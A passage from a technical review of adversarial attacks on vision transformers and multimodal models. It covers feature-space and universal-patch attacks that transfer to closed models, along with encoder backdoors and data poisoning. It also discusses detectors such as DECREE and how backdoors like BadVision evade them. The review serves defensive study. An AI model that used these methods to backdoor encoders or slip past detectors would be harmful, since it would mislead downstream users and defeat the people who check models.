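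Compounding could produce this pattern. If every layer enlarged a disturbance by 30%, twelve layers would enlarge it 23-fold. But the attack's design also favours the pattern. It targets the last class token and has to keep the pixels nearly unchanged, so similarity is bound to be high at the start and low at the end. An attack on an early layer, or on the patch tokens that a segmentation system uses, could produce a different curve. Damage tends to appear late for this attack on one ViT-Base, but showing that this is a general property of transformers would require tests with other attacks and encoders.

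Khan and Krawczyk also use amplification to explain why larger DINOv2 backbones did worse in their defect detector. The table gives results under PGD on MVTec-AD. The last column, per-region overlap, measures how well the detector locates defects.

| DINOv2 backbone | Parameters | AUROC under attack | Per-region overlap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 76.2% | 64.4% |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 68.0% | 51.3% |
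| ViT-Large | 304 million | 69.8% | 46.1% |

Depth does not explain these numbers well. ViT-Small and ViT-Base both have 12 layers and differ in width, yet most of the loss occurs between them. ViT-Large has twice as many layers as ViT-Base and a slightly higher AUROC.

A more serious problem with using the table to compare backbones is that Khan and Krawczyk measured all three with their defence switched on, which is why ViT-Small scores 76.2% here and 25.8% above. Part of that defence is a small network that corrects the features and learns from only four pictures. This network is wider for the larger backbones, so it has many more weights to learn from the same four pictures and may work less well. Khan and Krawczyk also kept most other settings fixed, and they note that ViT-Small had already been the best choice for this type of detector on clean images. The result is a good reason to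 test the small model first when building a similar detector, but showing that larger encoders are more fragile in general would require attacking all three without the defence.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the network

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a ViT-Base before and after fine-tuning meant to make it more robust. "Adversarial" in the title is misleading, because the training images were corrupted with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, not with perturbations chosen by an attacker. Each copy of the model was fine-tuned on 10,000 images with one type of corruption at one of three strengths.

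Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy images. Fine-tuning on noise also had almost no effect on accuracy for blurred images. Accuracy on undamaged photographs hardly changed. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so training for one end of the frequency range gave almost no protection at the other.

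To see what had changed, Gao and colleagues first measured how widely each token spreads its attention, using the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij} ,$$

which is low when a few patches receive most of the weight and high when many share it. Blurring an image altered this spread more in the original network than in the copies fine-tuned on blur. For noise, the difference appeared mainly in layers 2 to 5 and then faded. The fine-tuned networks also arrived at the correct class in an earlier layer.

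The second measurement used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a feature vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each non-zero entry stands for one recognisable pattern. Gao and colleagues trained them on the output of the second-to-last transformer layer and compared the lists for a clean image and its blurred version. The similarities had nearly the same distribution in the original network as in the copy fine-tuned on the strongest blur. Gao and colleagues suggest that the gain in accuracy may not depend on fundamentally different representations.

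That reading is reasonable for mild fine-tuning on blur, in one ViT-Base and at one layer. Even there, two networks can have the same distribution of similarities while using different patterns, and a small change along the head's direction $w$ could improve accuracy with little effect on the overall similarity. The reading should not be extended to training against PGD, which alters a network much more. Such training shrinks the pixel gradients by a factor of 50 to 100, and examples from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues show that it also concentrates them along the edges of objects, which is the pattern SGA uses to rank models.

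## Attacks made from a shared public encoder

An attacker can use a public encoder to shift an image's features without knowing the task, labels or head of the product under attack.

The attacker must know which encoder the product uses, but this is often easy to guess. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* that few organisations can train such models and that most users download them from the same websites. One of these, Hugging Face, publishes download counts. In June 2023, a handful of CLIP models had far more downloads than the others offered for zero-shot classification.

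### Moving features without knowing the task

An attack on a finished classifier maximises its loss. With $f$ for the encoder, $h$ for the head and $y$ for the correct label, it looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(h(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big) .$$

A feature-space attack needs neither $h$ nor $y$. It looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) ,$$

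where $d$ is a distance between feature vectors, often one minus their cosine similarity. PGD works on this objective as usual, starting from a small random perturbation because the gradient at the clean image is zero.

The attacker doesn't know the head's direction $w$, but moving the features far enough usually works anyway. Take a two-class head with no constant term, which gives the clean features $z$ a score of $s = w^{\top}z$. If the attacked features $z'$ have the same length as $z$ and a cosine similarity of $c$ to it, the new score is

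$$w^{\top}z' = c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\|z\|_2\; w^{\top}u ,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to $z$. At $c = -1$ the score becomes $-s$, so every head of this kind gives the opposite answer, whatever its $w$. At $c = 0$ nothing remains of the original score, and the answer depends on $w^{\top}u$, which the attacker did not choose. With two classes the answer may still be right by luck, but with 1,000 classes that is unlikely.

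*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes a variant that pulls an image's features towards those of a chosen reference image, so that a product built on the encoder tends to treat the two alike. The paper reports success against encoders from 10 self-supervised training methods, again without knowledge of the product's task.

Inkawhich and colleagues used feature-space attacks against detectors that reject unfamiliar images. A product may need such a detector because a general encoder responds to far more kinds of object than the task includes. Moving an ordinary image's features away from their original values made the detector reject the image. The reverse attack started from random noise and used only the name of one class, which CLIP's text encoder converted into target features. Of 1,000 noise images aimed at pet breeds, 77.8% received the intended label from a CLIP model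 not used to make them, and most also passed the detector.

Attacking only the encoder also takes less computing time. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model that combines CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder with a language model. They measured its captions with CIDEr, which scores agreement with human-written captions. On the COCO photograph collection, the strongest attack through the whole model lowered the score from 115.5 to 3.1 and took an estimated 42 hours for the full test set. VEAttack, which uses only the encoder, lowered it to 7.1 in 8.5 hours with a budget of 4/255. Its images also disrupted question answering, whereas images from a whole-model attack on captioning had little effect on that task.

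### Class token or patch tokens

Linear classifiers often use a vision transformer's class token, while LLaVA passes the patch tokens through a small connecting network to the language model. Mei and colleagues compared attacks on each kind of token, using the cosine similarity between clean and attacked tokens. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's CIDEr score on COCO and its percentage accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

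| Tokens attacked | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Class token | 43.6 | 25.5 | 56.0 | 50.0 |
| Class and patch tokens | 22.0 | 10.5 | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| Patch tokens | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

Attacking the tokens that the language model receives worked best. Adding the class token weakened the attack, probably because part of the perturbation went into changing a vector that LLaVA doesn't use. The choice of distance mattered even more. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the caption score at 4/255 fell only to 39.6.

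Mei and colleagues also prove that a change in the patch tokens reaches the language model if the connection is a single matrix $W$:

$$\|\Delta z_{\text{language}}\|_F \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\, \|\Delta z_{\text{patch}}\|_F .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ scales the length of any nonzero vector. If $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is above zero, $W$ cannot map a nonzero change in the features to zero. The proof does not establish whether the model's answer changes, because $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ may be tiny and LLaVA-1.5 connects its vision encoder and language model with a two-layer network instead of one matrix. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

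Performance fell less on question answering than on captioning, perhaps because a language model can often guess an answer from the question alone. Mei and colleagues found that the model's average attention to the image was slightly lower when answering questions (0.08) than when writing captions (0.10).

### Attacking every layer

An attacker who doesn't know which tokens or layers a product uses can attack all of them. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, do this with an attack called Patch Representation Misalignment (PRM), which minimises

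$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \frac{f_l^{\,p}\cdot f_l'^{\,p}}{\|f_l^{\,p}\|\,\|f_l'^{\,p}\|} .$$

Here $f_l^{\,p}$ is token $p$ after layer $l$ for the clean image, and $f_l'^{\,p}$ is the same token for the attacked image. Each term is one cosine similarity. Because every token counts separately, the attack has to disturb the whole image rather than just a few patches.

Hu and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-B/16 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on more than 20 models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. For comparison, they maximised the training loss of SAN, a segmentation model that uses the same encoder. The table gives each model's usual score, where higher is better.

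| Model and task | No attack | Attack on SAN's loss | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeOP, segmentation | 48.7 | 37.2 | 5.7 |
| CAT-Seg with ViT-L, segmentation | 62.0 | 51.0 | 21.6 |
| Detic, detection of classes not in its training | 27.8 | 18.8 | 5.2 |
| OpenFlamingo, captions | 87.3 | 64.5 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA, captions | 106.9 | 100.7 | 57.0 |
| LLaVA, questions | 54.1 | 52.3 | 37.6 |

The attack on SAN's loss did not fully transfer, even to other segmentation models. PRM did more damage to every model in the table. Hu and colleagues also found that attacking all layers worked better than attacking only the last layer or a middle one.

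*VEAttack* gets stronger results from the last layer alone because its surrogate, CLIP's ViT-L/14, is the same encoder that LLaVA uses. PRM's surrogate was a different CLIP model. VEAttack removed 94% of LLaVA's caption score at 4/255, compared with 47% at 8/255 for PRM. The two papers did not test the same version of LLaVA on the same images, but the gap suggests that an attacker gains a lot by guessing the encoder correctly.

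### Attacking attention

Attention decides which patches contribute to each token, so an attacker can also try to redirect it. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, compare the clean attention weights $A$ in the last layer with the attacked weights $A'$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atn}} = \sum_{h}\frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\sum_{r=2}^{N}\sum_{c=2}^{N} A_{h,r,c}\, A'_{h,r,c} ,$$

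where $h$ runs over the attention heads and $N$ is the number of tokens. Attention weights are never negative, so the sum is smallest when each patch attends to patches it previously ignored. The indices start at 2 to leave out the class token.

Silva and colleagues compared this attack with one that pushes the image's embedding (its output feature vector) away from the clean one, and with a combination of the two. The table's first row gives the attack success rate, and the other rows give the model's score under attack. The depth score is an error, so a higher value means more damage.

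| Test | Budget | No attack | Embedding | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, ViT-B/16 | 2/255 | – | 97.9% | 86.4% | 98.4% |
| Captions, BLIP-2 (CIDEr) | 8/255 | 129.1 | 19.4 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Depth error, DINOv2 ViT-B | 8/255 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Segmentation, DINOv2 ViT-B | 8/255 | 0.450 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that attention matters more for tasks that depend on spatial detail, and the embedding for tasks that depend on the picture's overall meaning. The formula may account for part of this, since it leaves out the class token that a classifier typically uses. The embedding attack's use of Euclidean distance may also matter, since Euclidean distance did much worse than cosine similarity in Mei and colleagues' tests on LLaVA. Showing that attention is the better target for captioning would require comparing the attention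 attack with a cosine attack on the patch tokens.

For segmentation, the attention attack did as much damage as an attack designed for that task. For depth, a task-specific attack caused about twice the error of the attention attack, 2.74 on the same model. Knowing the task can still help an attacker, but the attention attack nearly tripled the depth error without that knowledge.

### One patch for every image

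The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. The attacker computes it once, on a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary pictures, by solving

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) .$$

The pattern can also be a patch that replaces a small area of the picture. The attacked image is then $x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m$, where $x$ is the original image, $p$ is the patch, $m$ is 1 inside the replaced area and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The patch is visible, so the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget doesn't apply. An attacker could in principle print it and stick it on an object.

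In *AdvCLIP*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) made such patches for five CLIP encoders. They trained a small network on image-text pairs from one dataset to generate the patch. The training pushed the features of each patched image away from those of the clean image and its text. It also changed which images lay close together in feature space, because increasing the distance alone had proved too weak. The patch covered about 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner. On a 224×224 image, that is a square about 39 pixels wide, which overlaps 9 of the 196 tokens of a ViT-B/16.

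A patch made with pictures from NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs, lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 88.8 points. The drop was 74.5 points for ViT-L/14. On Pascal-Sentence, a small benchmark, the patch also lowered accuracy at finding the right text for a picture by 66 points, compared with 15 points for an older patch method. When Zhou and colleagues mixed noisy pictures into the training of the downstream models, patches still lowered the Pascal-Sentence score by 77 points.

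*AdvCLIP* states that transformers were easier to attack than convolutional networks. Its retrieval results support this for ViT-B/16 but not for transformers in general. With the NUS-WIDE patch, the convolutional ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than ViT-L/14 on all four retrieval datasets.

A universal patch suits an attacker who cannot process each image, for example one who wants to disrupt a camera. Perturbations made separately for each image are harder to see and suit someone who uploads pictures. *AdvCLIP* pasted its patches into image files, so its results do not show how well the patches would survive printing and changes in lighting and angle.

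### How much the attacker needs to know

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these attacks fail when developers train their own layers or retrain the whole encoder. They trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, using the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Oxford Pets and Oxford Flowers datasets. Each classifier had either one or three new layers, and training changed either those layers alone or every weight. Only two of the backbones were transformers, both small and pre-trained with DINO. The rest were convolutional.

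Each classifier in turn served as the target, and the others from the same backbone served as surrogate models, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. A surrogate could differ from the target only in its dataset, for example, or share only the backbone with it. Arakelyan and colleagues also ran a white-box PGD attack on each target, a black-box attack that only queried the target, and a "backbone attack". The backbone attack runs PGD on the cosine distance between clean and attacked features, using the public backbone without any surrogate head.

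Surrogate attacks weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the target had retrained all its weights or only the new layers. Not knowing the dataset mattered less, and not knowing the number of new layers mattered least. If the target froze the backbone and trained only the new layers, surrogate attacks came close to white-box success. If the target retrained all its weights, the attacks were much weaker, and knowing the rest of the training recipe hardly helped.

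The backbone attack was more effective than the black-box attack and almost all surrogate attacks, and often came close to the white-box attack. It remained effective whether or not the target had retrained the backbone. It probably beat most surrogate attacks because a surrogate's gradient partly reflects the attacker's own head, which may have learned the wrong task.

The comparison with black-box attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed the black-box attack only 10 queries per image. They used Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which allows it up to 5,000. The result shows that a public backbone helps an attacker more than 10 queries do, but a black-box attack with thousands of queries to the product might still be more effective than the backbone attack.

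The success rate also counts images that the target would have misclassified without any attack. For backbones pre-trained to add colour to grey pictures, the rate averaged 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time, so the classifiers' poor accuracy may explain these figures as much as the strength of the attacks does.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tested whether the backbone's weights are more useful to an attacker than everything else about the target. They trained two sets of classifiers from one ResNet-50, with the same recipe except for the batch size, and used one set as surrogates to attack the other. The backbone attack did at least as well on average. This supports the conclusion that the recipe adds little once an attacker has the backbone. They conclude that the weights alone are as useful as complete knowledge of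 the training recipe, but the surrogates had started from the same backbone, so their attacks drew on both the backbone and the recipe.

### When the encoder is a different one

An attacker who guesses the wrong encoder has to rely on the attack transferring to the right one. Inkawhich and colleagues measured this transfer on pet-breed classifiers built on frozen encoders, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The target encoders were DINOv2 and SWAG, which was trained on weak labels. The table shows the accuracy of each target's linear classifier under attacks made with different encoders.

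| Encoders used for the attack | DINOv2 ViT-L | SWAG ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| SWAG ViT-B | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP models and DINOv2 ViT-B | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIP models and SWAG ViT-B | 30.6% | 4.8% |

Attacks made with a smaller model of the same family were nearly as effective as those made with the target, and combining models from different families worked best. Attacks made with only two CLIP models also did serious damage, although neither target was trained on image-text pairs like CLIP was. Random noise of the same size had very little effect in a similar test on CLIP models.

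Other measurements show much weaker transfer. Mei and colleagues attacked OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at the same budget of 16/255 and tested the images on other vision-language models. Caption scores fell by only 5% for Qwen-VL, which uses a larger CLIP-style encoder, and by 43% for MiniGPT-4, which uses BLIP-2's encoder. Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP's ViT-B/16 and tested the images on two other vision-language models, ALBEF and TCL, where at most 6% of searches for the matching text failed.

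These results are compatible because Inkawhich and colleagues optimised their perturbations for transfer. They attacked several encoders at once and randomly resized the image during the attack, while VEAttack used a single encoder. The perturbation budget also matters, and Crawford and colleagues' work on small networks suggests why. Most of their successful attacks at 1/255 exploited blind spots specific to one set of weights, but hardly any did at 8/255.

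Shared pre-training appears to help transfer more than shared architecture. When Hu and colleagues repeated their attack on encoders with CLIP's design but trained to classify labelled images, it transferred much less well to models built on CLIP. In tests by Mei and colleagues, perturbations made on adversarially trained versions of CLIP transferred better than those made on the original. Perturbations made on one such version lowered Qwen-VL's caption score by 27%, compared with 5% for those made on the original. They suggest that a robust encoder resists superficial changes, so the attack has to find changes that also affect other models.

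### Closed multimodal models

The image encoders in commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini are not public, but images altered using open encoders can still affect these models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 multimodal models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on three open CLIP encoders and tried to make each model describe a different picture from the one it received. Its method beat earlier attacks on every closed model tested, and its success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 was 12.3 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack.

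Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the model described both the attacked image and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success, so descriptions that matched only part of the target may have counted. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports results for stricter thresholds on six closed models. M-Attack, an earlier method, succeeded on 2% to 22% of images at a threshold of 0.8, and on 0.2% to 6% at 0.9. The paper's own method reached 18% to 54% at 0.8.

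The low figures at strict thresholds measure how often the attacker obtains one particular description, so they do not show that the closed models are safe. Getting any wrong description is easier, and may be enough for someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that are supposed to respect price limits, gives rough figures for how the choice of surrogate models affects an attack's success. Perturbations made on a single open vision-language model succeeded against GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time. Using two models raised this to 41%, and using four raised it only to 45%. In a separate comparison of encoders, which the paper calls preliminary, success fell from 82% on the reference CLIP encoder to between 39% and 52% on three others.

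*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) still describes earlier targeted attacks as having limited effect on advanced closed models. It attributes this partly to attacks that copy only the overall features of the target picture, or that match details which look alike to one encoder but not to others. The paper reports that its own method, which matches groups of patches and gives less weight to doubtful matches, consistently outperforms earlier ones.

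Arakelyan and colleagues cite Katzir and Elovici (2021), who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular image would fool an unseen model. This matters most when failure has serious consequences, for example when a few rejected uploads lead to a blocked account.

### Using an unmodified public encoder

A developer who uses a public encoder unchanged should assume that the attacker has white-box access to it. Keeping the head secret and limiting queries offer little protection, because a feature-space attack requires neither the head nor queries. A robustness test should include a feature-space attack on the encoder, which shows what an outsider can already do, and PGD through the whole product, which covers an attacker who also obtains the head.

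A robustness test has to attack the features that the product uses. For a vision-language model like LLaVA, these are the patch tokens, and attacking only the class token would make the system look several times more robust than it is. VEAttack reduced the COCO caption score by 91%, averaged over three such models, at a perturbation budget of 2/255. A team that tests only at larger budgets might not notice that perturbations this small are effective.

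Choosing a less common encoder makes it less likely that an attacker's encoder will match it exactly, but only while the choice is secret. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) lists several recent open models that no longer use CLIP's ViT-L/14, including Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, each with its own image encoder. The weights of these encoders are also public, so an attacker who learns which model a product uses can attack its encoder directly.

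Full fine-tuning helps more because it weakened surrogate attacks considerably, but it did not stop the backbone attack. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) likewise assumes that adversarial images can remain effective after fine-tuning. It also notes that developers control fine-tuning and the design of the downstream model, but not pre-training. They can therefore fine-tune for robustness, switch to an encoder trained to resist attacks, or add a defence around a frozen encoder.

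Two products built on the same encoder are a poor check on each other. Hu and colleagues found that one attacked image often caused the same mistake in models for different tasks, such as reporting a person who wasn't there. A model with different pre-training is a better check, but an attacker can include both encoders in the attack, as Inkawhich and colleagues did with CLIP and DINOv2.

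## Checking downloaded encoders for backdoors

A backdoor is already in the weights when the user downloads the encoder. The encoder gives normal features for ordinary images, but for images that contain the trigger, it gives the features of a target the attacker chose. The trigger can be as simple as a white square that works on almost any image, because it doesn't have to exploit an accidental weakness as perturbations made from a clean public encoder do.

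Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the test images don't contain its trigger. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) built one traffic-sign classifier on a clean encoder and another on a backdoored copy. The classifiers were 81.8% and 82.3% accurate on clean images, respectively, but the second assigned 98.6% of images with the trigger to the class the attacker had chosen.

### How a trigger takes on the features of a target

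BadEncoder fine-tunes a copy $f'$ of a clean encoder $f$. The attacker needs a trigger $e$, a set $D$ of unlabelled images and one reference image $r$ of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck. With $s$ for cosine similarity and $x \oplus e$ for image $x$ with the trigger added, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(r)\big) \;+\; s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big) .$$

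The first term gives every triggered image the features of the truck. The second keeps the truck's own features unchanged, and the third does the same for clean images, which preserves accuracy. Without the third term, clean accuracy on one task fell from 76% to 50%, and the attack failed because the classifier no longer recognised the truck.

A new final layer $h$ doesn't remove the backdoor, because $h$ receives only features. If $f'(x\oplus e)$ is nearly the same as $f'(r)$, $h$ will nearly always give both the same label. When the user trains $h$ on clean, correctly labelled images, $h$ learns to label those features "truck", which completes the attack.

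The attack depends on the classifier recognising the reference image. The success rate (the share of triggered images that receive the target label) was 99.7% with one truck photograph, but 11.6% and 0.2% with two others. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker can avoid the risk of choosing a poor reference by using several.

The attack's success rate ranged from 95.0% to 99.7% across six combinations of pre-training data and task. The encoders were small convolutional networks, and the white square covered about a tenth of each 32×32 image. The attacker doesn't need the original training data. The success rate was still 85% to 98% when $D$ was 10,000 photographs of food.

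### Poisoned captions

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data without ever touching the weights. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) pasted a small checkerboard onto images and paired them with captions that mentioned the target class. They then trained CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder on three million image-caption pairs. When 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the data, were poisoned, the models gave the target label to about half of the images with the checkerboard in zero-shot classification. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed to poison about 1% of a supervised classifier's training data.

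The captions have to vary. If they were all the same, training could match the pairs by changing the text encoder's output for that one caption and leave the image encoder unchanged. With many different captions, changing the image features is easier.

An attacker needed even less poisoned data to make the model misclassify one particular image, succeeding 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs in three million. The backdoor was less reliable when the user trained a linear probe, and sometimes failed there even though it worked with zero-shot classification.

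At the same 0.01% rate, an attacker would need to poison 40,000 of the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP. Placing that many by hand would be a lot of work, but *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) cites work in which researchers cheaply gained control of part of a public dataset as large as CLIP's.

### Backdoors in vision-language models

BadEncoder works poorly on the large encoders inside vision-language models. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports that on the CLIP ViT-L encoder used by LLaVA-1.5, BadEncoder succeeded on about 2% of images and ruined the model's ordinary performance. The paper's own attack, BadVision, replaces BadEncoder's white square with a faint pattern over the whole image, limited to 8/255.

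BadVision first optimises this pattern on the clean encoder to move features towards the target image, so fine-tuning has less to change. On COCO photographs, the average similarity to the target's features was 0.29 without a trigger. A universal perturbation raised it to 0.55 on the clean encoder, and LLaVA described the target in 21% of cases. With the backdoored encoder and its trigger, similarity reached 0.85 and LLaVA described the target every time.

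LLaVA's scores on clean images fell by only 1.4 points on average. Because LLaVA's developers freeze the image encoder, the same backdoored file also worked in the larger 13-billion-parameter version without further training. Backdooring a second encoder, the EVA ViT-G in MiniGPT-4, gave success rates of 98% to 99%.

Full fine-tuning, which retrains every weight, used to be a reasonable defense against encoder backdoors. It cut the success rate of one older backdoor, which relied on frozen layers, from 99% to zero. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) describes a backdoor that full fine-tuning switches on. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on data like the victim's and finds a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the encoder on the task and the trigger together and, before releasing it, trains it to stop responding to the trigger.

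In a ResNet-50 for classifying aerial photographs, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images before the victim fine-tuned the model and on 87% afterwards. When the attacker and victim used different aerial datasets, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on a CLIP transformer and 56% on DINOv2. These rates were 49% and 40% when counting only images whose label changed to the target.

The attacker has to guess well which task the victim will fine-tune the encoder for. A backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers changed 45% of labels on that task, but only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits. The attack is therefore less likely to work through a general-purpose encoder than through one aimed at a particular field, such as medical scans.

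### Where the weights came from

The easiest check is to compute the cryptographic hash of the downloaded file before loading the model and compare it with the hash the original developer publishes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. The published hash should preferably come from the developer's own site, because someone who uploads an altered copy elsewhere can post a matching hash beside it.

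Jia, Liu and Gong consider two attackers: a third party who republishes an altered copy of a clean encoder, and a provider who plants the backdoor before release. A matching hash rules out the first attacker but not the second. The hash would also match if an honest developer had trained the encoder on poisoned captions, because the official file itself would contain the backdoor.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since converting a file to another format or rounding its weights also changes the hash. The simple remedy is to download the original. If someone has adapted the encoder to a specialized field, that isn't possible, and the user has to trust everyone who changed the weights.

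### Searching for a small trigger

Scanning a finished classifier is an unreliable way to find a backdoor in its encoder. Neural Cleanse, an older detector, checks whether an unusually small pattern can make the classifier assign images to a particular class. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers on one backdoored encoder. Neural Cleanse flagged only the one whose classes included the attacker's target.

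Feng and colleagues' detector, DECREE, examines the encoder directly and needs no labels. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger makes all images look alike. The average similarity between features of triggered images was 0.99 in one such encoder, compared with 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern with this effect:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(E(x'_p),\, E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99, \qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t .$$

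Here $E$ is the encoder, $t$ is the pattern, and $m$ sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The indices $p$ and $q$ run over a batch of $N$ images. Any encoder will give similar features if the pattern covers enough of the picture, so DECREE flags the encoder if the pattern is smaller than a tenth of the maximum size.

DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All the encoders were convolutional, and the backdoors were strong and used patch triggers. Feng and colleagues warn that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole image.

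An attacker can also train an encoder to evade DECREE. When Feng and colleagues made the features of triggered images less alike, DECREE's score rose to 0.14, above the threshold of 0.1 below which it flags an encoder, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. BadVision evades DECREE without this loss. During training, Liu and Zhang search for other patterns that make images' features alike, as DECREE would, and teach the encoder to respond to them as the clean encoder does. The backdoored CLIP and EVA encoders scored 0.220 and 0.498, about the same as the clean ones, so raising the threshold wouldn't help.

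DECREE also missed all ten Poison-then-Hide models it scanned, five before fine-tuning and five after. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a more specialised detector, did better. It searches for image-wide trigger patterns using 1,000 unlabelled images, and it detected 94% of backdoored CLIP models whose text prompts had been part of the tuning. Jin and colleagues adapted it to their attack, and it flagged all five of their CLIP models. Repairing the models with the recovered trigger cut the attack's success rate to 2.15% and left clean accuracy at 95.07%. CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP, raises some false alarms, and has not been tested against triggers that are meaningful objects rather than patterns.

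### Screening images for triggers

A user who can't confirm that an encoder is free of backdoors can check each incoming image for a trigger. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers an image's patches one by one in random order and tracks how the image's features change. The features of a clean image change gradually, while those of an image with a trigger hardly change until the covering disrupts the trigger, then change abruptly.

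This method caught 97% of the images carrying BadVision's trigger, where an earlier detector caught 7%. It also flagged 24% of clean images. If 5% of incoming images carry a trigger, as in this test, more than four out of five alarms are false. That share rises when attacks are rarer, so the method suits a system that can send flagged images to a person for review.

Other detectors look for a mismatch between an image and its features. *DEFUSE* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to estimate how likely the image is given the features. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder's features with those of trusted encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, on the theory that large encoders trained independently come to represent images in compatible ways. This comparison is mainly useful when the suspect encoder does something the trusted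 ones can't, because otherwise the user could switch to a trusted one.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Cleaning the encoder on trusted data doesn't require finding the trigger. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares plain fine-tuning with distillation, which trains a new "student" network to imitate the old one. Its method, MIMIC, starts the student from random weights. The hope is that a backdoor stays inactive on clean images, so the student has little chance to copy it.

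Imitating only the final features still passed on much of the backdoor, which worked in 69% of attacks. MIMIC therefore also matches which regions of the image each layer responds to, and gives more weight to layers that share more information with the final features. It used 2,000 clean images, 4% of the pre-training set. The same share of CLIP's data would be 16 million image-text pairs. Because of this, and because the experiments covered only a small ResNet-18, a large transformer could need much more data and computation.

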